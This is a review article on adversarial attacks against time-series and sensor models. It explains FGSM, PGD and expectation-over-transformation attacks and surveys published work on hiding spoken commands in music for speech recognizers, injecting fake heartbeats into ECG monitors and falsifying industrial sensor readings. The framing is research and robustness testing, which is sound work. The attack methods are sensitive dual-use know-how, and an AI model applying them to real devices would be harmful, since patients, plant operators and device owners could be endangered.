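# Adversarial robustness of time-series and sensor models when perturbations must be physically plausible

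## What adversarial testing is and what image research takes for granted

In adversarial testing, a tester searches for small changes to a machine-learning model's input that make its output wrong. A change chosen for this purpose is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers developed the method on photographs, where a change too faint to see can turn a correct label into a confident wrong one, and later applied it to models that process heart traces, engine noise, electricity meter readings and other sensor data. Because sensor readings differ from photographs, a method copied directly from image research can find failures on inputs that no sensor would produce and miss failures that might occur in ordinary use.

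Any such test depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gave the standard questions. The first is whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). The second is whether the attacker knows the model's internals and training data (white-box access) or can only submit inputs and see the returned labels (black-box access). The third is what the attacker may alter.

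Adversarial testing also applies to systems that nobody is trying to fool. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, a neural network that helps operators at CERN align a bent crystal, which steers stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. The perturbations represent electronic noise and beam fluctuations, and the search looks for the worst noise the machine could plausibly produce.

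### Budgets and attack formulas

The perturbation set contains every perturbation $\delta$ that the test allows. A model is robust at an input $x$ if it gives $x+\delta$ the same label as $x$ for every $\delta$ in that set. An attack is a search for a $\delta$ in the set that changes the label. Finding one proves that the model is not robust at $x$, but a failed search is inconclusive because a better search might have succeeded.

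Most tests define the set by a norm budget, a cap on the size of the perturbation. Three ways of measuring size are common:

- L0 counts the readings that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one reading.

The L-infinity budget was first justified by the precision of the instrument. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. Yet their experiments on handwritten digits allowed changes of 0.25 to pixel values running from 0 to 1, because the digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made human perception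 the explicit justification, choosing the allowed set of changes to capture perceptual similarity between images.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also supplied the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on input $x$ with true label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each reading, the direction of change that raises the loss. Taking only the sign moves every reading by the full budget $\varepsilon$. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 version that divides the gradient by its length instead, so influential readings move further than the rest.

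Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any reading outside the allowed set $S$ to the nearest permitted value. Papers on time series often use the closely related basic iterative method (BIM).

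In a made-up example, a sensor on a failing pump bearing records the temperature once a minute, in degrees above normal. The last five readings are (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7). The alarm is a logistic regression with weights (−2, −1, 1, 1, 3) and a constant of −1.7, and a positive score means "fault". The attacker has a budget of 0.15 and a step size of 0.1.

| Stage | Readings | Score | Probability of fault |
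|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| After step 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Step 2, after projection | 0.25, 0.35, 0.25, 0.45, 0.55 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The alarm stays silent. A single FGSM step of 0.15 would have produced the same input on this model because, as *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) notes, the attack direction never changes when the model is linear. In a neural network the direction changes along the way, which is why smaller steps help. Mądry's group started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and repeatedly reached similar losses. This is decent evidence that the search is thorough, though it comes from images.

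Lowering the last reading alone by 0.34 also silences the alarm. The two perturbations have almost the same L2 size, but on a chart the PGD perturbation is a slight flattening with a wobble, while this one is a sudden drop in the final minute. The PGD series also dips at the third minute, which may not be physically possible for a heavy steel housing that is warming up, and neither formula includes a check for this.

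The score can also shift further when the input is longer. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a linear model's score can shift by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of readings and $m$ is the average size of a weight. In the example, five readings gave a shift of 1.2. With 500 readings and the same average weight, the shift would be 120.

### Three tasks and a sliding window

The bearing alarm is an example of classification, in which a model assigns a stretch of readings to one of several classes. In forecasting, the output is a number or a run of numbers, such as tomorrow's electricity load. There is no label to flip, so an attacker tries to distort the forecast instead. *INTARG* (2026) lists attacks that steer a prediction towards a chosen value or push it systematically too high or too low. In anomaly detection, a model learns what normal operation looks like and scores new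 readings by how far they depart from it. An attacker may want to hide a real fault or set off false alarms. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) seeks to certify such detectors by proving that no input change within a stated limit alters the output.

All three tasks usually run on a sliding window. The model takes the most recent readings as one input, gives an output, then drops the oldest reading, adds a new one and runs again. If the window holds 600 readings and advances one at a time, each reading is part of the input for 600 successive outputs.

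### Four assumptions that sensor data break

Image researchers can usually assume that people won't notice a perturbation with a small norm, that inputs are independent of one another, that an attacker can change every pixel, and that the harm from an attack is one wrong label. These assumptions are close enough to true for photographs that researchers seldom argue for them in papers.

A small norm is a poor guide to what people notice on a chart. Between two beats a heart trace is nearly flat, and one reading lifted off the line shows up as a spike, however little it adds to the L2 total. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) likens altering one point in a series to altering a whole line of an image. In a comparison on ten public datasets, *TSFool* (2022) found that FGSM, PGD and three other attacks from image research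 produced relative perturbations above 15%, against roughly 3% to 8% for the other five methods in the comparison. (That paper proposes a less visible attack of its own, so its authors had a reason to like this yardstick, and the ratio is a calculation, not a count of what viewers spotted.)

Unlike separate photographs, successive windows of a time series share nearly all their readings. In the CERN scans, each window is the previous one updated with one new measurement. An attack that perturbs each window independently would need the same beam-loss reading to have different values in successive windows. Fink and colleagues therefore require consecutive perturbations to agree wherever the windows overlap. This requirement is still unusual. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticizes forecasting attacks for treating each input separately, as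 if it were an image.

Some of a model's inputs don't come from a sensor. The CERN network takes 630 values per channel, and when a window is shorter than that, the software fills the gap with zeros. Noise in the beam can't change those zeros, but an off-the-shelf attack will, because it treats them like any other input.

Counting wrong labels also treats errors with different consequences as equal. If the CERN network reports alignment at a poor angle, operators may stop the scan early, and the crystal will work poorly. If it misses the right angle, they repeat the scan and lose scarce beam time. An isolated wrong label may have no effect, since operators act on the trend over many windows.

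### Imperceptible, plausible, realisable

Gilmer et al. objected that much research on defending image models guarded against invisible changes without showing that any attacker needed the changes to be invisible. They separated an indistinguishable perturbation, which leaves an input nobody can tell from the original, from a non-suspicious input, which only has to look real. The difference matters in a control room, where the operator has no clean copy of the data to compare with.

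A perturbation to sensor data can have three distinct properties. It is imperceptible if a person looking at the data would not notice the change. It is plausible if the changed readings could have come from the real process and its sensors. It is realisable if the attacker has a way to produce the changed readings in time.

Suppose the recorded temperature in a cold store climbs three degrees over twenty minutes. The rise is obvious on a chart, but it is plausible because propping the door open would cause it. An image-style budget of a tenth of a degree would exclude this rise from the test, even though an attacker could use one like it to conceal an attack.

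Suppose the same thermometer reports in steps of 0.1 degrees, and an attack adds 0.003 to one reading and subtracts 0.004 from the next. Nobody would see these changes on a chart, but they are implausible because the thermometer cannot output such values. A one-line format check would catch them.

A perturbation can also pass both of those tests and still be impossible for an attacker to produce. PGD works on the whole window at once, so it may make a small, natural-looking change to a reading from ten minutes ago. An attacker who can only warm the sensor from now on cannot make that change. Conversely, holding a lighter to the thermometer is a realisable attack that is neither imperceptible nor plausible. It might still work if nobody is watching and the software doesn't check its inputs.

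### The first attacks on time series

The early studies drew none of these distinctions. In a 2018 paper, an attack fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on one simulated dataset. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues ran the first broad test a year later, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019). They used the 85 datasets of the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series from the University of California, Riverside. They trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on each dataset, then perturbed the test series using FGSM and BIM with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1.

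On average, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. It is unclear from the paper whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but some individual results are clear. BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21% on spectra of cured ham, and FGSM reduced it from 100% to 50% on coffee spectra. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, the lead author's thesis (Ismail Fawaz, 2020), gives the same averages from the same study, so it is not a second measurement. Short series were harder to attack, as the $\varepsilon m n$ rule would suggest. The Italian power-demand series, which have only 24 readings each, were the second hardest, and FGSM needed an $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.3 in the paper's plotted example.

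The perturbed series also reduced the accuracy of a different network, by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM. The team calls this a black-box attack, but the setup favors the attacker because both networks were trained on the same data.

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, also attacked older methods. Using 42 UCR datasets of heart, eye-movement, blood-pressure and other sensor signals, they attacked a fully convolutional network and a classifier that gives a new series the label of its nearest neighbour under dynamic time warping, a distance that stretches time to align two series before comparing them. The second classifier has no gradient to follow, so they trained a small "student" network to imitate its answers, then trained another network to turn ordinary series into adversarial ones against the student. In the black-box version, they saw only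 the attacked model's labels, not its training data.

White-box attacks on the convolutional network found by far the most adversarial series. On the Wafer dataset they found 2,805, compared with 543 for the black-box version. The paper's text is inconsistent about whether black-box attacks found more against the convolutional network or the nearest-neighbour classifier, but the detailed counts show fewer against the convolutional network on most datasets. These are raw counts, so they can't be compared across datasets of different sizes. They also depend heavily on the attack's settings. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks found nothing when pushing series towards class 1, but all four found some when Karim's team switched the target to class 2, so the zeros for class 1 are not evidence of robustness.

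Neither team asked whether a sensor could have produced the altered series. Ismail Fawaz and his colleagues let each reading change by up to 0.1, independently of its neighbours. They took this cap from image papers and used the same value for engine noise, kettles and coffee. Karim and colleagues set no cap and only penalised large changes, and the mean squared change reached 0.449 on one dataset. A cap of 0.1 per reading limits the mean squared change to 0.01, so if both teams left the archive's scaling alone, nearly all of Karim's perturbations were larger than the earlier test allowed. Both experiments edited stored files, and neither team explained how an attacker could alter a live reading, though the threat scenarios were realistic enough (passing off Robusta beans as Arabica, hiding an engine fault). Seven years later, *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based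 Temporal Editing* (2026) still lists attacks that respect temporal dependency and smoothness as an important research challenge.

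## Which readings can be changed, and by what route

Before choosing an attack or a budget, a tester has to decide what the attacker can reach. The first studies of time series skipped this step and edited every value in a stored file. Five questions cover most of the decision:

- Which channels can the attacker read?
- Which channels can the attacker write to, and how far can each one move?
- Can the attacker query the model, and what comes back?
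- How much computing time is there for each reading?
- Is the cause an adversary, or the worst noise that the equipment could plausibly produce?

An attacker who can change a sensor's readings may not be able to see them. PGD requires the whole window before it changes anything, but someone heating a thermometer may have no view of its output. The attacker may also be limited in which values they can write to a channel. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sulfuric acid tank. An attacker who falsifies its readings to hide an overflow must know the highest level the system monitors and keep the false readings below it.

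*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attacks by whether they need the model's gradients, its confidence scores or only its labels. An attacker with no access to the model can prepare the perturbation on a public substitute model and hope that it transfers. Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their survey because they consider them less realistic against working industrial systems. A tester can still use gradients, since a model that survives a better-informed attack is more likely to survive a less-informed one. However, if the tester can change readings that no attacker could, the test will produce failures that cannot happen in a real attack.

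Many published attacks are too slow to use on live data. The attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) took about an hour on one graphics card to alter a single speech recording. A heart monitor typically takes 300 to 360 readings a second, which leaves about three milliseconds to alter each one. Some attacks compute changes as the data arrive, but otherwise the attacker must prepare a perturbation in advance that works on heartbeats not yet recorded.

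If noise causes the perturbation, the only remaining question is which readings it can change and how. The CERN test therefore needs no assumption about an attacker's knowledge of the network. The testers can use everything they know to find the worst case, provided that the beam and the electronics could produce it.

### Four routes to the model's input

A physical process acts on a sensor, the sensor's electronics produce a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into numbers, and a network carries the numbers to software that may combine them with other data. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages.

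| Route | What it allows | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical stimulus at the sensor | Acting from outside, without touching the equipment | Exact values, changes to past readings and often one direction of change (a heater cannot cool a thermometer) |
| Interference with the sensor's electronics | Changing the signal while the process itself stays normal | Anything that later filters remove, and exact timing unless the attacker can also read the signal |
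| Altered network messages | Exact values on every channel the messages carry | Values that the message format forbids, and channels that travel by another path |
| Corrupted outside data | Reaching every model that uses the same feed | Changes to the site's own sensors, or changes between the feed's updates |

Attackers who alter a reading later in the chain generally have more precise control but need more access. Someone playing sound from a loudspeaker in the street doesn't have to log in to anything, but the sound reaches the microphone mixed with echoes and traffic noise. Someone who has broken into the plant's network can send the exact values that PGD produced. Wang and colleagues note that many older industrial devices lack strong security and are now on networks connected to office systems, which makes this route easier than it used to be.

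An attacker with network access is also limited in what they can change. Some models look for intrusions in the traffic itself. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker can change the flow rate or the number of acknowledgement packets in that traffic, but not the protocol type or the duration of the flow, because changing those would break the attack that the traffic carries. A compromised link may carry readings from only some of a plant's sensors, so the false values have to agree with true ones arriving by other paths.

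Trippel and colleagues (2017) found that sound could alter the output of accelerometers, which are built to measure movement, without a wired connection.

False outside data can cause errors in a model whose own sensors are working perfectly. Suppose an electricity-load model uses a regional weather feed. An attacker who falsifies the temperature forecast can make the model predict the load for a cold evening, but the meter readings in the same window stay accurate, and a rooftop thermometer would reveal a large falsification. The attacker can change the forecast only when the provider publishes a new one, perhaps once an hour, so a test that perturbs the weather input independently at every time step overstates what the attacker can do.

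Few published attacks use any of these routes. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers that has not been peer-reviewed, scores the realism of each paper's threat model from 1 to 3. An unconstrained digital attack gets 1, a digital attack with physical limits gets 2, and an attack tested physically under realistic constraints gets 3. The average was 1.7. The survey found hardware tests only for WiFi and radar sensing, with success rates of 70–97%, and none for motion sensors worn on the body. Digital attacks succeeded 85–98% of the time. These ranges come from different attacks, and according to the survey, published studies probably over-represent successes, so the overlap is poor evidence that digital attacks still work on hardware.

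The same survey describes an attack on radar gesture recognition that changes only the padding around a gesture. If software adds that padding, as it does at CERN, no movement in front of the radar could produce the change, so the attacker would need access to the software.

### Why perturbations weaken, and how averaging compensates

A perturbation that starts outside the computer can lose its effect in four ways. Equipment can filter out some frequencies. For example, a small loudspeaker plays little deep bass, and heart monitors discard slow drift and mains hum. Distance and obstacles weaken the signal. Background noise adds changes that the attacker didn't choose. The perturbation may also arrive earlier or later than the readings it was meant to alter.

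Small errors in delivering a perturbation can make an attack fail, as the bearing alarm from the previous section shows. PGD silenced the alarm by moving each of the five readings by 0.15, which brought the score just below zero. The alarm still sounds if the perturbation loses a fifth of its strength on the way, which leaves the score at 0.04, or if it arrives a minute early or late.

The attacker can plan for timing errors. The second pattern in the table changes the five readings by (+0.30, +0.30, −0.15, −0.30, −0.30), values chosen to work whether the pattern starts on time, a minute early or a minute late. An error of a minute shifts the pattern by one reading, and the part that falls outside the window has no effect.

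| How the perturbation arrives | Score with the original pattern | Score with the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On time | −0.20 | −1.25 |
| One minute late | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| One minute early | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| On time, a fifth weaker | 0.04 | −0.80 |

The second pattern needs twice the budget and has a different shape. Doubling the original pattern without changing its shape would leave a score of 0.10 when it arrives early, so the alarm would still sound.

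Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). In the notation of the previous section, an untargeted version is

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Here $t$ is one way the environment might alter the input, such as a particular echo, delay or loss of volume, $T$ is the distribution of conditions the attacker expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $T$. In practice, the attacker estimates this average from random samples. At each step, the attacker draws some conditions, applies them to the perturbed input, and backpropagates the loss through them to the perturbation. A targeted attack instead minimizes the average loss for the label the attacker wants.

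Athalye's team also limited the perturbation as the classifier receives it, which is unusual. They constrained the expected distance between $t(x+\delta)$ and $t(x)$ instead of the size of the attacker's original $\delta$. For a sensor these can differ greatly, because a filter may remove most of a perturbation that was large at the source.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" also tested EOT on 3D-printed objects. With colors chosen by EOT, the image classifier labeled a turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, and a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. The paper found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, as in the bearing example. This helps the defender somewhat, because an attacker who doesn't know the conditions has to make a bigger change, which is easier to notice.

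EOT depends on the chosen distribution $T$. If $T$ omits an effect that occurs in the real installation, the attack may fail there, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the model is robust when the simulation was poor.

### Speech recognition over the air

Speech recognition is the best-developed case because the sensor is a microphone and anyone can buy a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner began by attacking DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, with digital files only. In every case they tried, they got the network to transcribe a recording as a phrase they had chosen. On average, the loudest point of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the loudest point of the recording, or about 3% of its amplitude.

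None of these examples survived being played through a speaker and re-recorded. Even adding random noise to the file could make them fail without changing how ordinary speech was transcribed. Carlini and Wagner used EOT to make an example that withstood such noise, but the perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 decibels.

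In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) made the attack work when played through the air. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in four-second music clips. They kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, which ordinary equipment reproduces well, and optimized it using 615 recordings of how real rooms echo, along with random background noise. The best examples worked on all ten plays from a speaker half a meter from the microphone and all ten from an FM radio.

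That 100% is partly a result of selection. For each combination of clip and phrase, the team played 500 intermediate versions ten times each and reported the quietest one that never failed, so a fresh set of plays might have given a lower rate. The comparison between the team's methods is more informative. None of the three techniques worked alone. The frequency limit and noise together could plant "hello world", but only with a perturbation about two and a half times as powerful as the music. Adding the room echoes cut the perturbation's power to about 12% of the music's for a Bach cello suite and 7% for a pop song.

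Between 32% and 56% of listeners, depending on the clip, still noticed something abnormal, though none heard the hidden phrase. One compared the sound to a bad Skype connection. Many people noticed the distortion and had an innocent explanation for it, so "plausible" describes the examples more accurately than Yakura and Sakuma's description of them as almost unnoticeable.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used whole sentences as targets and tried to hide the perturbation better. They used auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. This worked well for files sent straight to the recognizer. 23% of listeners thought the altered recordings contained noise, compared with 19% for the originals.

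They then ran EOT over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested the results in 100 new ones. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded 0% of the time in the new rooms, as did Qin's masked examples when prepared without the room simulation. EOT raised the success rate to 63%. Combining EOT with masking lowered it to about 50%, and 83% of listeners heard noise, against 6% for clean recordings in the same experiment. Because the new rooms came from the same simulator, these results are evidence that the attack works in unfamiliar real rooms only to the extent that the simulator models rooms accurately. The team acknowledged that the examples did not yet work fully over the air.

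A simulation doesn't have to copy one room exactly, though. *Imperio* (2019) describes an attack on an older type of speech recognizer in which simulated echoes produced more robust examples than measured echoes did, so an attacker may not need to visit the room beforehand. The attack worked over several meters, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) also draws random room echoes during the search, and it cites another team's success at distances of up to six meters.

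Making a speech recognizer output an exact phrase by playing audio aloud was still difficult in a small recent test. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played adversarial audio from a portable speaker to a laptop running Wav2Vec2, a model first published in 2020. To generate the audio, he used more than 700 simulated rooms, a filter imitating the speaker and microphone, random time shifts and auditory masking. The best example produced the exact target phrase in four plays out of ten. It took 11.5 hours to generate, and listeners could still hear it as noise.

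Protopopov also removed the steps one at a time. Without the room simulation, the word error rate (here, the share of words that differ from the target phrase) rose from 9% to 87%, and no play succeeded. Without time shifts, one play in ten succeeded, and without the speaker and microphone filter, two did. Ten plays are too few to tell which of those last two steps matters more, but removing the room simulation clearly weakened the attack.

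The attack unexpectedly worked better with masking. Without it, the success rate was zero, even though the search no longer had to keep the perturbation quiet. The difference may be due to search time, since the masked version ran for 11.5 hours and the unmasked one for only an hour. The two were not compared at equal computing time.

An attacker who only wants to ruin a transcript has an easier job. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a recording's speech features, a numerical description of its sounds, and rebuilt the audio from them. They prepared the attack on Whisper-small, a public speech recognizer, so they needed no access to the target model, the larger Whisper-large. Its word error rate on the altered files reached 53%, though the files were fed in digitally, not played through a loudspeaker in a room.

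Liao's and Protopopov's results measure different threats. Protopopov needed every word of a chosen phrase to be transcribed correctly, while Liao's group needed only transcription errors. The group's method also resynthesizes the whole recording instead of adding a faint signal to it, so it has no simple waveform budget. Tests that allow only small additions to the waveform would exclude this attack, yet it produced word error rates of 67–71% on versions of Whisper-small trained to resist waveform perturbations. The best of five waveform attacks reached at most 39% on those models.

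### Injecting heartbeats through a wire

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested a heart monitor in hardware. They attached an electrode to a healthy volunteer's chest and used an audio mixer to add their own signal to the sensor's output. A converter digitized the sum, and software filtered it and split it into heartbeats. A neural network then assigned each beat to one of five classes, including normal, S (early beats that start in the upper part of the heart) and V (early beats that start in the lower part).

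The processing limited what the attack could do. A filter removed frequencies outside 0.5 to 50 Hz, so the search penalized them. Large perturbations could make the software detect heartbeats that didn't exist, so the team capped the amplitude. They couldn't compute a new perturbation fast enough for each beat or place one at an exact point within the beat. They therefore used EOT over many kinds of heartbeats and random positions to produce one short pattern for each target class.

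On stored data, the S pattern succeeded 65.4% of the time and the V pattern 56.2%. In the hardware test, the equipment monitored the volunteer's heart for five seconds, estimated the rhythm, and then injected a pattern 40 times during a two-minute recording. Over ten recordings, the S pattern added an average of about five S beats per recording and the V pattern about three V beats, a success rate of roughly 8–12%.

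The team counted these successes by comparing total beats in each class with recordings made without injection, and did not check whether each injected beat changed its label. The network already misread 11.6 normal beats per recording as S beats without any attack, so an increase of five is small by comparison, and the experiment involved only one person. However, counting only the intended class may understate the disruption. In the V test, the published counts appear to include about 45 beats per recording in another abnormal class, so an attacker who wanted any false alarm might have been much more successful than the headline figure indicates.

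Timing probably explains part of the drop from the digital results. The equipment spaced its patterns by the average heartbeat interval over the previous five seconds, but the actual interval varies from beat to beat. Ono and colleagues also suspected hardware noise and errors in stretching the pattern to fit each beat. The patterns were larger and less smooth than earlier heart-trace perturbations tested only on stored files, and they admitted that a specialist would find the trace suspicious.

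They also considered who could carry out the attack. Patients have access to the monitor but probably not to the network's parameters. An insurer might profit from false diagnoses but would have little access to the device. A manufacturer could build the circuit in. The researchers concluded that hospital staff were the most likely attackers because they might have both access to the device and inside knowledge of the classifier. This answers the checklist well, but it raises the question of why hospital staff would go to the trouble.

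### Whether an attacker needs subtlety

Someone who can alter readings often has a cruder option than a subtle perturbation. A person standing near a voice assistant can say "open the door" out loud. A patient who wants a normal heart trace can put the monitor on a healthy friend. An intruder who controls every sensor message in a plant can replay yesterday's data. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same objection about invisible changes to images.

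The objection is strong where an attacker controls the entire input and nobody checks it. A robust model then provides little protection, because the attacker can supply false data that describe a normal day, and the model will correctly classify them as normal. Money would be better spent on securing the sensors and messages.

An attacker also has to avoid changes that would set off an alarm or be noticed by a person. A reading above the acid tank's monitored maximum would draw attention even if it fooled the model, and a voice command fails if the device's owner hears it and cancels it. In a hospital, a flat line or an impossible heart rate would bring a nurse to the bedside, while a few extra abnormal beats might lead to a prescription. Ono and colleagues note that three or four S beats in a row can be enough to suggest a problem, so a dishonest doctor wouldn't need the attack to work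 every time.

Limited access to channels has a similar effect. An attacker who controls a flow meter but not the level gauge can't replay a normal day's flow readings, because they wouldn't match the gauge. An attacker who can only corrupt a weather feed can't set the load forecast directly. The remaining option is an adversarial search for a change to the accessible channel that has a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

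Subtlety in this sense means avoiding the checks the installation actually has, such as a person listening, a range limit or a second sensor, and has little to do with a small norm. A tester can find out whether it matters by first trying crude attacks such as a constant value, a replayed recording or a steady offset. If one of them succeeds, an elaborate gradient attack adds little evidence that the system is vulnerable. If the checks stop them all, the perturbation set should include only perturbations that would pass those checks.

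The objection that an attacker would have cruder options doesn't apply to tests for worst-case noise. Errors from a worn cable or a drifting sensor involve no attacker, and equipment produces small errors every day.

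## Setting limits on the change to a single signal

Once a tester knows which readings can change, they must decide how far and in what pattern. Wessell notes in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers often apply distance measures from image research to time series by default. Several other limits are available, and each defines a different set of allowed perturbations. Any of them can wrongly admit changes that no sensor would produce or exclude changes that real sensors produce every day.

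### Caps scaled to the reading or to its noise

A cap of 0.1 on each reading means little until one knows what the 0.1 is a fraction of. A tester can scale the cap to the reading itself or to the sensor's noise:

$$|\delta_i| \le \rho\,|x_i| \qquad \text{or} \qquad |\delta_i| \le k\sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is a fraction such as 10%, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sensor's noise, and $k$ is a multiple that the tester chooses.

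The first version depends on where the unit has its zero. With a 10% limit, a thermometer reading 20 °C has a budget of 2 degrees, but the same temperature expressed as 293 K has a budget of about 29 degrees. At 0 °C the budget is zero. A percentage makes more sense for quantities with a true zero, such as flow or electrical power, but it still allows no change to the reading of a flow meter on a stopped pump, even though the meter's electronics are noisy.

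The noise-scaled version doesn't have this problem. Converting from Celsius to kelvin leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, and converting to Fahrenheit multiplies both the noise and the budget by 1.8. However, $\sigma$ has to be the sensor's noise, not the spread of the whole recording. Suppose a cold store's temperature has a standard deviation of 3 degrees over a week and its thermometer has noise of 0.05 degrees. If a researcher rescales the series to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, a cap of 0.1 allows changes of 0.3 degrees, which is six times the noise.

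Even a well-scaled cap fits real noise badly when it applies to each reading separately. Suppose a window has 600 readings, the cap is $3\sigma$, and the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one reading to the next. About one reading in 370 falls outside the cap, so the cap excludes the four in five windows of genuine noise that contain at least one such reading. It also allows a perturbation that moves all 600 readings by the full $3\sigma$ at once, which noise would essentially never do.

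An L2 cap addresses the second problem. For ordinary noise, the sum of $(\delta_i/\sigma)^2$ over the window is about 600 and exceeds 684 in only 1% of windows, whereas moving every reading by $3\sigma$ gives 5,400. Capping the sum at 684 would still let one reading jump by $26\sigma$, so a tester can add a per-reading cap of about $4.3\sigma$, which 99% of ordinary-noise windows also satisfy.

These caps still ignore the order of the readings. A steady offset of $1\sigma$ and a rapid zigzag of $1\sigma$ have the same norm, though they look different on a chart and have different physical causes.

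### Smoothness, and what heart specialists noticed

A PGD perturbation is flat where neighboring gradients have the same sign and jumps where the sign flips, so on an electrocardiogram it looks like a square wave. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) considered these artifacts physiologically implausible and built an attack without them.

They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. It was 88% accurate on ordinary test data. Their attack optimizes a rough pattern $\theta$ but adds only a smoothed version of it to the trace:

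$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta \circledast K(s_i, \sigma_i)$$

Each $K$ is a Gaussian kernel, a set of weights, and $\circledast$ uses those weights to replace every value with a weighted average of its neighbors. Here $\sigma_i$ is the width of the kernel, not a noise level. The team used five kernels spanning 5 to 19 readings. Since the weights of each kernel add up to 1, the smoothed perturbation can't exceed the cap $\varepsilon$ on $\theta$. Smoothing also reduces the largest possible jump between neighboring readings from $2\varepsilon$ to about a third of $\varepsilon$.

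The smooth attack changed the network's diagnosis on 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly. Two clinicians then compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class. (That is 98.6%, a figure the paper's text wrongly gives as the share of altered traces that the network misdiagnosed.)

In a second test, the clinicians tried to tell which trace in each of 100 pairs was altered. They succeeded 95% of the time with PGD and 62% with the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%, so smoothing removed most of the visible evidence but probably not all of it, and Han's description of the traces as indistinguishable is slightly overstated. Altered traces would be harder to spot in a hospital than in this test, because a doctor normally has no original for comparison.

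The smooth examples didn't depend on exact values either. Han and colleagues added random noise to them, smoothed the result again, and still got adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings on which the attack had worked. This would help an attacker who can't deliver a perturbation precisely, although the researchers only altered stored files.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, put smoothness into the distance measure instead. They took the differences between neighboring values of the perturbation and calculated their variance:

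$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

They attacked a 34-layer network using recordings from the same public dataset Han used. They tried three versions of the search, which minimized the squared L2 norm, this smoothness score, or the score plus a small L2 term. All three nearly always produced the intended diagnosis, so they differed mainly in how the altered traces looked.

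To compare them, 57 people without medical training saw an original trace and two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each comparison, and the majority decided. The majority chose the smooth version over the L2 version in 81% of 600 comparisons, and the combined version over the L2 version in 84%. They chose the smooth version over the combined one 60% of the time. These relative judgments are good evidence that smooth changes look smaller, but people could still have noticed the changes.

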